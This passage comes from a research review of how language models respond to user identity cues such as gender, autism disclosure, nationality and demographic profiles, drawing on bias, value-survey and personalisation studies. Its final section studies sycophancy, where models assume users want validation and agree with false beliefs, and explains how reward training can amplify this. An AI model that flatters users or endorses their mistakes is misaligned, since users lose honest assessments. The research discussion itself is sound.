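- In Gemma, stereotypes significantly affected most groups. For users who had introduced themselves as non-binary or White, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe gave the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group only 24% to 39%.
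- In Llama, the effect was mainly on gender, with the probe giving the wrong one up to 38.6% of the time.
- OLMo was also affected mainly by gender stereotypes, though it often lost track of stated identities even in neutral conversations. Its probe accuracy for age fell to 67%.

The probes are an imperfect measure. When users revealed nothing about themselves and discussed only neutral topics, Gemma's probe became more erratic as the conversation went on, and for age both Gemma's and Llama's probes drifted towards "child". Some errors may therefore come from using a probe on conversations much longer than those it was trained on. The models' visible answers give firmer evidence, but of a smaller problem. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often in its indirect answers, and only for gender, where the increase was 8 to 26 percentage points. Because users stated their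 identity before the stereotypical topics came up, the experiment shows that an early statement can lose its influence, but it doesn't test whether users can correct a mistaken guess after the model has made it.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it writes. They took the probe's weights for the identity the user had stated, multiplied them by a fixed factor and added the result at several layers. By the end of the conversation, the model gave the stated group the highest probability in more than 77% of cases, and in 100% for many groups. When the factor was too large, the answer broke down into nothing but the group's name.

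Steering towards "no information" mostly failed for users who had not introduced themselves. The models' indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. So the repair works only when the user's correct identity is known, and it makes the model refer to that identity more. A man who likes clothing design probably cares more about whether the assistant recommends a good pattern-cutting course than whether it remembers his gender.

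### Advice after a user discloses autism

People often disclose a diagnosis, unlike a name or a hobby, in the hope of better advice. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, collected 345,000 responses from six models to see how disclosing autism changes the advice they give. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 common stereotypes about autistic people. For the stereotype that autistic people are introverted, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. The six models then wrote variations, which produced 120 scenarios per stereotype.

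The models had to choose one of two options in each scenario. In some prompts the user disclosed autism and in others revealed nothing. The researchers also tried the stereotypical trait itself ("introverted") and its opposite ("extroverted"), to check that a scenario was sensitive to the trait it was supposed to test. They measured the effect of disclosure as:

gap = |P(disclosed) − P(not disclosed)| / the larger of the two

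Here P is the share of answers that recommend a given option. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining a social invitation in 74.4% of answers when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% when the user did not, so its gap is (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4 = 0.79. Averaged across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. Four kinds of dilemma showed significant effects in at least five models:

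| Dilemma | Advice that disclosure favoured | Largest gap | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social invitation | Decline | 0.79 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| A favourite or something new | Stay with the favourite | 0.73 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Going on a date | Stay at home | 0.40 | Llama 4 Scout |
| Confronting someone | Let it go | 0.20 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Disclosing autism had almost no effect in scenarios about honesty, meanness or low intelligence, so the models did not apply every stereotype they could have learned. They also did not treat "autistic" simply as another word for "introverted" or "obsessive". If they had, disclosure would have changed the advice most in the same scenarios where the trait did, but the average correlation between the two effects was only 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. Each scenario had just ten answers per condition, and the resulting noise would lower any correlation.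 Still, a general tendency to advise caution may explain more of the pattern than the separate stereotypes do.

Whether the cautious advice is wrong depends on the dilemma. On dating, Wohn and colleagues cite research that autistic people are about as interested in romance as others but have fewer opportunities. Assuming a lack of interest would therefore be a mistake even on average. For the evening out, the user has already said they are exhausted, and some autistic people have good reason to avoid burnout. The experiment also exaggerated the role of the cue, because its prompts began "I have the following attribute" and the models could not suggest going for just an hour.

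The researchers showed examples of the changed advice to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed with one another and sometimes judged the same tendency differently in different situations. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while another thought the advice made some sense. A participant who found the advice stereotyped complained that it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". One participant objected that such advice keeps a person safe but is "not helping you be you", while another appreciated the caution because they did not want to be pushed into burnout.

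Most participants would still disclose their autism when asking for personal advice, and only one would not. Several preferred to describe relevant traits rather than give the label. One recommended asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers, which is a changed-cue experiment that users can run themselves. The model's explanations also affected participants' judgement. One had assumed that the reasoning behind a statistical difference was condescending, but changed their mind after reading a rationale about the user's comfort. A plausible rationale can make a group-based guess look like attention to the individual, even though the model would give much the same rationale to another autistic user.

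No single response to the cue would have satisfied all 11 interview participants. The interviews can't show how common each view is, because the sample was small and the researchers selected the examples.

### Political opinions that carry over

Some cues about a user persist across conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination that were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in the United States. They stored the opinions in either the user's custom instructions or ChatGPT's memory, then asked eight questions in new chats. They compared the answers with those from an account without stored opinions.

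When the user asked for three ways to improve the world, the Republican version with custom instructions recommended church programmes, less regulation and secure borders. The Democratic version recommended education for girls, climate action and human rights. None of the four stored opinions was about any of these subjects. Someone who supports gun rights and also worries about the climate would have no reason to suspect that the list left out climate action because of their opinion on guns.

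To compare the wording of two answers, the researchers divided the number of distinct words they shared by the total number of distinct words across both. The Democratic versions overlapped with the comparison account's answers by 0.31 to 0.32 on average, and the Republican versions by 0.25 to 0.26. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu take this as support for earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left by default. But the two Republican versions overlapped with each other by only 0.23, less than either did with the comparison account, so chance and formatting seem to affect the measure heavily. The contrast in subject matter is striking, but the study is too small to show how often it would recur, and most questions had only one answer per version.

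### Different cues lead to different conclusions

A researcher who finds that models treat women and men differently after reading "I am a woman" might expect the same result from a woman's name. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested that expectation with seven models and more than 10 million responses. They conveyed a user's age, gender or race in six ways:

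- a name or an outright statement, each placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts before the conversation
- an earlier conversation written by a real person from the group
- an earlier conversation written by a language model imitating such a person

The models answered 1,666 questions on subjects such as medical symptoms, legal problems, salaries and quarrels from an internet forum. The questions formed eight tasks, and each kind of cue was tested for three attributes, which gave 24 comparisons between groups per cue. Stating the attribute outright in the user's message produced a significant difference in 20 of the 24. A name in the system prompt produced one in only a single comparison, and real conversation histories, which Weeber and colleagues consider the most realistic cue, produced one in nine comparisons.

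Which groups the models treated differently also depended on whether the cue was a conversation history or an outright statement. Real histories led to a difference in nine cases, and another cue reproduced exactly the same differences in only two of them. On the forum quarrels, histories tended to lower the models' accuracy for White users and raise it for Black users, while statements had the opposite effect. Across all questions, the answers under different cues still correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 because the question largely determines the answer, so two cues can produce highly correlated answers and still lead to opposite conclusions about who is worse off.

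The researchers used only five real histories per group and did not control their topics, so a difference between groups may partly reflect what those people had talked about. A parallel study, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), found the strongest effects for dialect and outright statements, as Weeber and colleagues report. But dialect was the weakest cue in Kantharuban and colleagues' experiment, which changed only some grammatical features.

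These results suggest that the large shifts that follow "I am Black" or "I am autistic" are a poor guide to the much larger number of users who reveal their identity gradually or only by name. The shifts are still good evidence about users who state it outright. These results also don't refute the findings on names, because Pawar and colleagues asked for suggestions that culture could easily influence, while most of Weeber and colleagues' questions called for a yes or no. The effect of a cue seems to depend as much on the request as on the cue itself.

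### Fairness that comes from missing the cue

A voice suggests the speaker's age and gender, so voice assistants receive cues about the user with every request. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that accept speech. To measure stereotyping, they had the models choose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of what the speaker had said. To measure personalisation, they told the models to adapt to the speaker, for instance by choosing between otherwise identical razors labelled for men and for women, or by answering in a style suited to a child or an adult.

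For gender, the models that stereotyped less also tended to personalise less when asked. The pattern was similar but weaker for age. A low stereotyping score may therefore mean only that a model makes little use of the voice. The researchers checked this by stating the speaker's age in text alongside the recording. The table shows how three models responded to elderly speakers. A balanced model would make the stereotypical choice 50% of the time.

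| Model | Recognised the speaker as elderly | Stereotypical choices, voice only | Stereotypical choices, age also stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 53.1% | 85.3% |
| Voxtral | 13.4% | 48.8% | 75.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44.3% | 54.2% |

All three models looked fairly balanced when given only the voice. Voxtral seldom recognised elderly speakers, and its balance disappeared when it was given their age. Qwen3-Omni could usually recognise them but did not use this information until it appeared in text. Only Audio Flamingo 3 stayed near balance in both conditions. A company that tested Voxtral for stereotyping using only recordings might approve it, then find stereotyping when a later version recognised elderly speakers better or an account profile supplied the user's age.

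The same information made personalisation much better. Models identified male speakers correctly 83% of the time on average, but picked the answer meant for men in only 32% of health questions and 51% of product questions. When the gender was stated in text, they did well for both men and women. Eight models are too few to show that reducing stereotyping must make personalisation worse, and nothing in the tests prevents a model from doing well on both. The difficulty is learning when the cue is relevant. The gender test was also very simple, since choosing a labelled razor requires no judgement about what the individual speaker would like.

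### When a cue is legitimate evidence

Using a cue can be the correct way to infer what someone wants. If people with a certain background want something more often than others do, an assistant following Bayes' rule should take that into account. Ignoring the cue leaves the person with a default designed around somebody else. For example, Kantharuban and colleagues found that answers to requests without racial cues were closest to those for White users. Wohn and colleagues add that ignoring a user's disclosed autism would be strange or even dismissive, since most people who mention it would expect it to affect the reply.

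This argument justifies giving the cue only as much weight as it deserves, and only until better evidence arrives. Suppose that 30% of people in general would rather stay at home than accept an invitation, compared with 60% of those who share some cue. If the assistant knows nothing else about the user, the cue should raise its estimate from 30% to 60%. The user then says they have looked forward to the evening all week. If someone who wants to go is 20 times as likely to say this as someone who would rather stay at home, the estimate that the user would rather stay at home should fall to 7% with the cue and 2% without it. The cue still multiplies the odds by the same amount, but its effect on the estimate has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 5.

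Sometimes an assistant should stop using a cue to guess who the user is. An interest in clothing design may be weak evidence that a user is a woman, but it is no longer evidence of gender once he has said that he is a man. The assistant can still recommend a sewing course because he likes making clothes, without first guessing his gender and then recommending what it associates with women. For requests like this, guessing the user's gender adds a chance of error and no useful information.

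A cue about the user can matter more when their remark is vague. The user who says "I'm not sure I'm up for it" hasn't decided whether they want to go, so knowing that crowds often exhaust them could reasonably affect the advice. This is one reason the participants suggested describing traits instead of a diagnosis, since a trait is more relevant to the decision and fits the person better.

Steering people towards neighbourhoods by race could reinforce segregation even if the assistant's guesses were right on average. Kantharuban and colleagues point to redlining, the practice that denied members of racial minorities housing and services outside certain areas of American cities. They argue that models should use identity only when the user wants it, and Ambilduke and colleagues similarly consider personalisation appropriate only when a user explicitly requests it. Neplenbroek and colleagues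 accept that guesses about identity can benefit users but argue that these guesses should not be based on stereotypes alone.

Even a rule that requires the user's consent has to distinguish between requesting personalisation and mentioning a personal detail. Someone may disclose autism to explain a quarrel with a colleague, without wanting gentler advice about Friday's party. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models may treat any explicit statement of identity as a request for personalisation, which would help explain why such statements had the largest effects. Studies with real users are needed to find out whether people want answers based on their identity at all.

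None of these experiments varies both the cue and what users say they want, although that would test the argument directly. In the invitation example, the difference between users with and without the cue should shrink from 30 points to about 5 once they say they are looking forward to the evening. If it stayed near 30, the assistant would be overriding what they said because of a group they belong to.

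## Value surveys and the difference between groups and individuals

Opinion surveys record what people actually think, which changed-cue experiments do not. Researchers most often use the World Values Survey, which has asked people about family, religion, work, politics and morality in seven rounds since 1981. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the latest round covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Researchers put the same questions to a language model and compare its answers with those of a country, a social group or a single respondent.

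### How the comparison works

Researchers first work out what share of a population chose each answer to a question. For the model, they either read off the probability of each answer or ask the question many times. They then measure the distance between the two sets of shares. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's probability would have to move along the scale of answers to match the people's. For a question with N possible answers:

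agreement = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone picks the first. A model that always picks the second answer is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always picks the last scores 0. If half the population picks the first answer and half the last, a model whose answers split the same way scores a perfect 1. But if it predicts each person's answer by drawing at random from that split, it will be wrong about half of them.

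Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 questions. Training on human feedback moved models toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One model trained this way gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to 2,556 questions from international surveys. The Anthropic model in the study answered most like people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

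Naming a country in the prompt could replace one error with another. When the prompt named no country, the model assigned a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%. About 31% of Russians gave that answer, and 42% found such sex acceptable.

### Whose values models express by default

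Newer models show a similar lean in replies to everyday requests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. For requests like this, the researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies that reflected opposing values. They then had 21 models reply to the same requests.

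The researchers placed people's choices and the models' replies on two scales that capture much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise personal autonomy. In every country, people's preferences covered all four combinations of these values. The models' English replies were almost all secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

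When a model wrote four replies to the same request, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. The figure rose to 60% when the prompt asked for four replies that represent diverse values, so the models were able to write traditional replies. But a grieving believer who only describes their loss will usually get a secular reply by default.

The developer's country makes little difference. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang et al., 2025) tested ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. Nineteen questions asked whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, and the models' answers were compared with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. Both sets of models resembled the Americans more. The average gap in similarity was 0.30, and only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling the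 model that it was Chinese narrowed the gap slightly. This fits the finding that Alibaba's Qwen predicted American car buyers better than Chinese ones. A second questionnaire, on moral foundations, gave similar results but is harder to interpret, because even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

"American" may still be a misleading label for these defaults. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with 95,000 survey respondents on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement. Most models differed more from their closest country than the two most different countries differed from each other. For 11 of the 21 models described in detail, answers also varied less than those of people within any one country. A model's answers to repeated questions vary for different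 reasons than different people's answers do, so this comparison is weak evidence about how broad a model's knowledge of human values is. But it suggests that users who reveal nothing about themselves will get replies that reflect much the same values.

Exact positions on such maps are unreliable. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten survey questions to 12 models in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Changing only the tone moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. For 42% of model-question pairs, rewording and chance produced more variation than differences between models did.

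This last result weakens rankings of models more than the evidence for a shared lean. If all the models give similar answers, modest noise will exceed the differences between them. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map were on the self-expressive side. The other two refused to answer some of the questions. The researchers asked everything in English, so the result may not hold in other languages.

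Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, looked for the same lean in the advice language models give. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised users from ten countries on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other models rated each piece of advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the user's country. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes in the training text.

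The direction of these gaps is more believable than their size. The study compares advice about arranged marriage with national attitudes to divorce, a different question. People who ask an assistant whether to accept an arranged marriage may also have more doubts about it than others in their country, so advice that matched the national average could be wrong for them.

### When the user names a country

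In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how a prompt mentions the user's country. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 12 countries and French-speaking Canada. For each answer, they measured the gap between the model and the people of that country on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt narrowed the gap compared with a plain question in English. Negative numbers mean the gap grew.

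| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the local language, no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| The user says "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| The model answers as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| The model predicts how someone from the country would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

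Asking GPT-5.4 explicitly to predict the answers of a country's people removed about a fifth of the original gap of 0.343, while telling it "I am from" that country removed only 2%. GPT-5.4 can therefore estimate national opinion better than its ordinary answers suggest, but chatbot users are much more likely to mention their country than to ask for a prediction about its people. The small effect of mentioning a country isn't necessarily a fault, because the prompt asked for the answer closest to "your view", and a user may not want the model to change its view to suit their nationality. However, an assistant that needs to infer the user's own view would do better to predict it explicitly.

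No prompt could have made the model's answers match everyone's, because the model gave one answer to each question and people's answers differed. The predictions helped most where national differences are large and well known, as on religion and in countries such as Jordan and Egypt. They helped little on questions about trust in institutions. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen's answers moved further from people's.

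### From national averages to individual people

Predicting one person's answers is harder. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, gave GPT-4o facts about individual respondents to the World Values Survey and had it predict their other answers. In the simpler version of the test, which merged similar answers, the results were as follows:

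| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographic details only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's own statements | 63.5% |
| Always choosing the world's most common answer | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the respondents most similar to the person | 73.7% |

Given 200 statements about a person's values, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did worse than a rule that ignores the person. In the last row, a simple search for people with similar answers was right far more often, so the statements did contain useful evidence. However, the search could use the other respondents' records, which GPT-4o did not have.

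In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with newer models. They built "digital twins" of 1,784 Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, and compared the twins with the people on 164 new outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. Accuracy was 0.748 with all the answers, 0.746 with only demographic details and 0.734 with no information. Random answers scored 0.629. Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results overall.

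The extra information did help the model tell people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with the people's answers. The average correlation was 0.20 when the model had people's full records, 0.15 when it had only their demographics, and 0.08 when it had no information about them. They give an example of how the correlation can rise without the predictions becoming more accurate. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that has only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while one with their full records might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the second model ranks the two people correctly.

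Most people in most countries rate family as important and bribery as wrong. If a model gives everyone these answers, its responses across questions will correlate well with those of almost every individual, even if it does not distinguish any of them from their neighbours.

### The test in "Alignment by Stereotyping"

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, examined whether models adapt to individuals or to their demographic groups. They took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. Seven models answered every question under three conditions:

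- With no profile, the model answered from its "general perspective".
- With a profile, the model first received the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.
- With a dialogue, the model read a conversation about careers or investments in which the same details came up gradually.

The paper measures accuracy as the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's, averaged over all 1,000 people. Because this is a correlation across questions, a model can score well without telling people apart. The answers also keep their original scales, some of which run to 4 and others to 10, and this difference alone would make even unrelated answers correlate somewhat.

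The second measure asks whether the model's answers are closer to the centre of the person's group than the person's own answers are. The centre is the group's median answer to each question. Suppose that there are three questions and the group median is (3, 3, 3). The person answered (1, 5, 3), and the model predicts (3, 4, 3). The distances from the centre are:

person: √[(1 − 3)² + (5 − 3)² + (3 − 3)²] = √8 = 2.83

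model: √[(3 − 3)² + (4 − 3)² + (3 − 3)²] = √1 = 1

The model is closer to the centre, so the person counts as pulled in. Zhong and colleagues repeated this for groups defined by each of the six attributes and averaged the results. For a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with another group member's, which gave a rate of about 50%.

| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career / investment dialogue | Pulled in, profile | Pulled in, dialogue |
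|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
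| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. In those five, the share of people pulled toward their group's prototype also exceeded the human baseline, reaching 83.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. To check that group membership mattered, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the share each time. For the same five models, the real labels gave a significantly higher share than the shuffled ones on all six attributes. They conclude that the models gained accuracy by replacing individuals with group prototypes.

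### Does the pull prove stereotyping?

A model that has only demographic details about a person should predict answers near the centre of that person's group. If it always gave the group's median answers, almost everybody would count as pulled toward the centre, yet no other guess would be closer on average. A model could match the human baseline by copying the answers of a random group member, but its average squared error would be twice that of predicting the group's mean. The 50% baseline therefore describes how people vary, and a good predictor could score well above it. The shuffling test can't distinguish bias from sound prediction either, because sound demographic predictions would also depend on the real labels.

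The measure also doesn't show whether the model moved in the right direction. In the example with three questions, the model's answers are 2.24 away from the person's, while the group median is 2.83 away. The person counts as pulled in even though the model predicted their answers better than the median would have. If the model had instead answered (5, 1, 4), it would have been wrong on every question, but the person would not have counted as pulled in. Llama 3.1 8B's low rate of 28% may therefore reflect erratic answers rather than answers tailored to each person, especially since its accuracy fell slightly when it was given a profile.

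Qwen2.5-7B is the best counterexample to the charitable reading that the pull is a side effect of better predictions. Its accuracy fell from 0.599 to 0.550 when it received a profile, yet its predictions for 69.4% of people were still pulled toward their group's typical answers. However, this rate was significantly higher with the real group labels on only three of the six attributes, so some of the pull may have been toward moderate answers in general rather than toward those of a particular group.

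Another measure from Zhong and colleagues separates sound group predictions from stereotypes more clearly. It divides the differences between groups in the model's answers by the differences between the same groups in the survey, so a model that predicted the groups accurately would score about 1. When given profiles, QwQ-32B scored 1.77, Qwen2.5-72B 1.46, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B about 1.40. These four models exaggerated how much groups differ, as Anthropic's earlier model did with Russians. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.03 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.95. GPT-5.1 therefore pulled in four people out of five without exaggerating the differences between groups, so its answers look more like a reasonable guess from limited information.

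A reasonable guess is still wrong for people whose views are far from their group's centre. But it is not stereotyping, because the profiles contained no evidence about the individual's values for a model to ignore. In one small experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 profiles that also included statements based on the person's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. The share of people pulled toward the centre rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. This is worrying, but the researchers report no accuracy for this test, so the answers may have become better or worse.

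### What the dialogues changed

Dialogues reduced the pull toward the group's centre in all seven models, most sharply in GPT-5.1, where it fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short list of demographic labels calls up a group prototype, while a conversation supplies details that weaken the prototype's influence. But the change did not bring GPT-5.1's answers closer to the individual's. Its accuracy with dialogues was 0.539 for careers and 0.574 for investments, both below the 0.584 it achieved with no information about the person.

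Part of the explanation is that GPT-5 wrote the users' messages from the demographic profiles and invented any further detail about a person's concerns. Such details could make the simulated users more distinctive, but they could not reveal what the real survey respondents believed. The topic of conversation also mattered. For the same set of people, GPT-5.1 pulled in 20.7% after a conversation about careers and 44.1% after one about investments.

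The length of the conversation had different effects on different models. The researchers cut the career dialogues short for 200 people and measured the share pulled in:

| Model | Profile only | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.7% | 61.6% | 56.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.9% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 72.9% |

After three turns of conversation, GPT-5.1 relied on the group about as much as it did with only a profile. A user who asks one or two questions may therefore benefit little from the conversation. With Qwen2.5-72B, even five turns made only a modest difference.

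Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between people and chatbots. Three of the four models they tested gave answers significantly further from the groups' centres after reading a conversation than after reading a profile. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was small and could be due to chance. This makes it more likely that real conversations weaken the influence of demographic labels. But the test measured only distance from the centres, so it can't show whether the models had learned what these 80 people valued.

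### Defaults that models share

Without a profile, every prompt was identical, so the answers show each model's default. Zhong and colleagues asked each model 20 times and took its most common answer to each question. The defaults of different models correlated with one another at 0.59 to 0.93, while their average correlations with individual respondents were only 0.34 to 0.60. Some of this difference is expected, because taking the most common of 20 answers removes random variation, while each respondent answered once. The mixed scales also raise all of these correlations. Without the same figures for pairs of national averages, the range of 0.59 to 0.93 is weak evidence of how unusual the models' agreement is.

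The wider evidence for shared defaults is stronger. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 models and found that they had the same lean in their replies to everyday requests, and Haslett and colleagues found the same lean in models from two countries. The defaults still differ in how well they match individual respondents. Qwen2.5-7B's default matched them best and Llama 3.1 70B's matched them worst, and in both the Llama and Qwen families the larger model's default matched them less well than the smaller one's.

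A default can also persist when the model has a lot of information about the user. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built from more than 500 answers gave responses closer to those of the same model with no information (an average difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Because different models' defaults overlap, a user whose values differ from them could check one assistant's advice with another, get the same assumption again, and mistake it for independent confirmation.

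## Reading the user as seeking approval

A model's defaults also affect how it interprets a user's reason for asking a question. When the model reads a question sycophantically, it assumes the user wants reassurance. A user who wanted an honest assessment may then mistake the comforting reply for one.

Sycophancy can be social, where a model excessively affirms a user's actions or feelings, or factual, where it goes along with a user's false belief, such as a wrong answer to a sum. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also treats agreement and flattery as separate behaviours. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons, so a high score doesn't show that a model has misjudged what the user wants.

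### A misread goal or a learned habit

A model may overestimate how likely the user is to want reassurance, and answer accordingly. Or training may have taught it to agree regardless of what it infers about the user, because raters liked agreement.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the model misreads the user's goal, it should become frank once the user says they want criticism, or once a researcher weakens the model's internal assumption that the user wants approval. A habit learned from ratings could persist after both changes. It should also get stronger as training puts more weight on ratings, even if the model's estimate of the user's goal stays the same.

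Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a habit could arise. Their analysis uses the same solution for reinforcement learning as the one for typicality bias, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward / β). Suppose a prompt contains a false belief. Let M₁ be the average of exp(reward / β) over the base model's answers that agree with the belief, and M₀ the average over the answers that correct it. Then:

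odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × M₁ / M₀

If the base model agrees 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 1 to 4. If M₁ is twice M₀, training raises the odds to 1 to 2, so the model agrees 33% of the time. The formula has no term for what the user wants, so training can increase agreement even if the model doesn't mistake the user's goal.

The researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement by generating, for each prompt, 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the answers with public reward models, which developers train to predict raters' preferences. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where rewards favoured agreement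 and fell on the rest, where they favoured correction.

The two explanations can also work together. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest that raters may prefer an answer because it feels supportive, often guessing that support is what the user wants. Training would then pass that guess on to the model. Raters may also share the user's mistake, so the researchers conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers.

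### What models assume about people who ask for advice

Cheng and colleagues test the goal-inference explanation in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions*. They used six sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice
- 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was in the wrong (in all of these posts, it was the author)
- 800 messages about conflicts between people
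- 7,283 trivia prompts, many of which include the user's own view of the answer
- questions containing false beliefs about cancer, from a test called Cancer-Myth
- ordinary chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection, for comparison

In the open version of the method, a model describes its three most likely interpretations of the user in its own words. One Reddit user had been parking in supermarket spaces reserved for groups such as expectant mothers, and asked whether this was a big deal. GPT-4o gave a 50% probability that the user was annoyed by the reserved spaces, 30% that they wanted justification, and 20% that they resented social rules. It did not list wanting an honest verdict, although the post asked for one.

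The researchers collected such descriptions for 500 messages from each set. In the three sets about advice and conflict, 26% of the assumptions contained the word "validation", compared with 2% for WildChat. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in all three, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For trivia, "seeking confirmation" was among the most common phrases, at 15%.

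In the scored version, models rate nine assumptions from 0 to 1. Five are about types of support that psychologists distinguish, such as emotional support and practical help. The other four are that the user seeks validation, seeks an objective view, is right, and knows more about the situation than the model. The table shows average scores for four of the nine.

| Assumption about the user | Reddit posts | Personal advice | Conflicts | WildChat |
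|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks validation | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Seeks emotional support | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Seeks information and guidance | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
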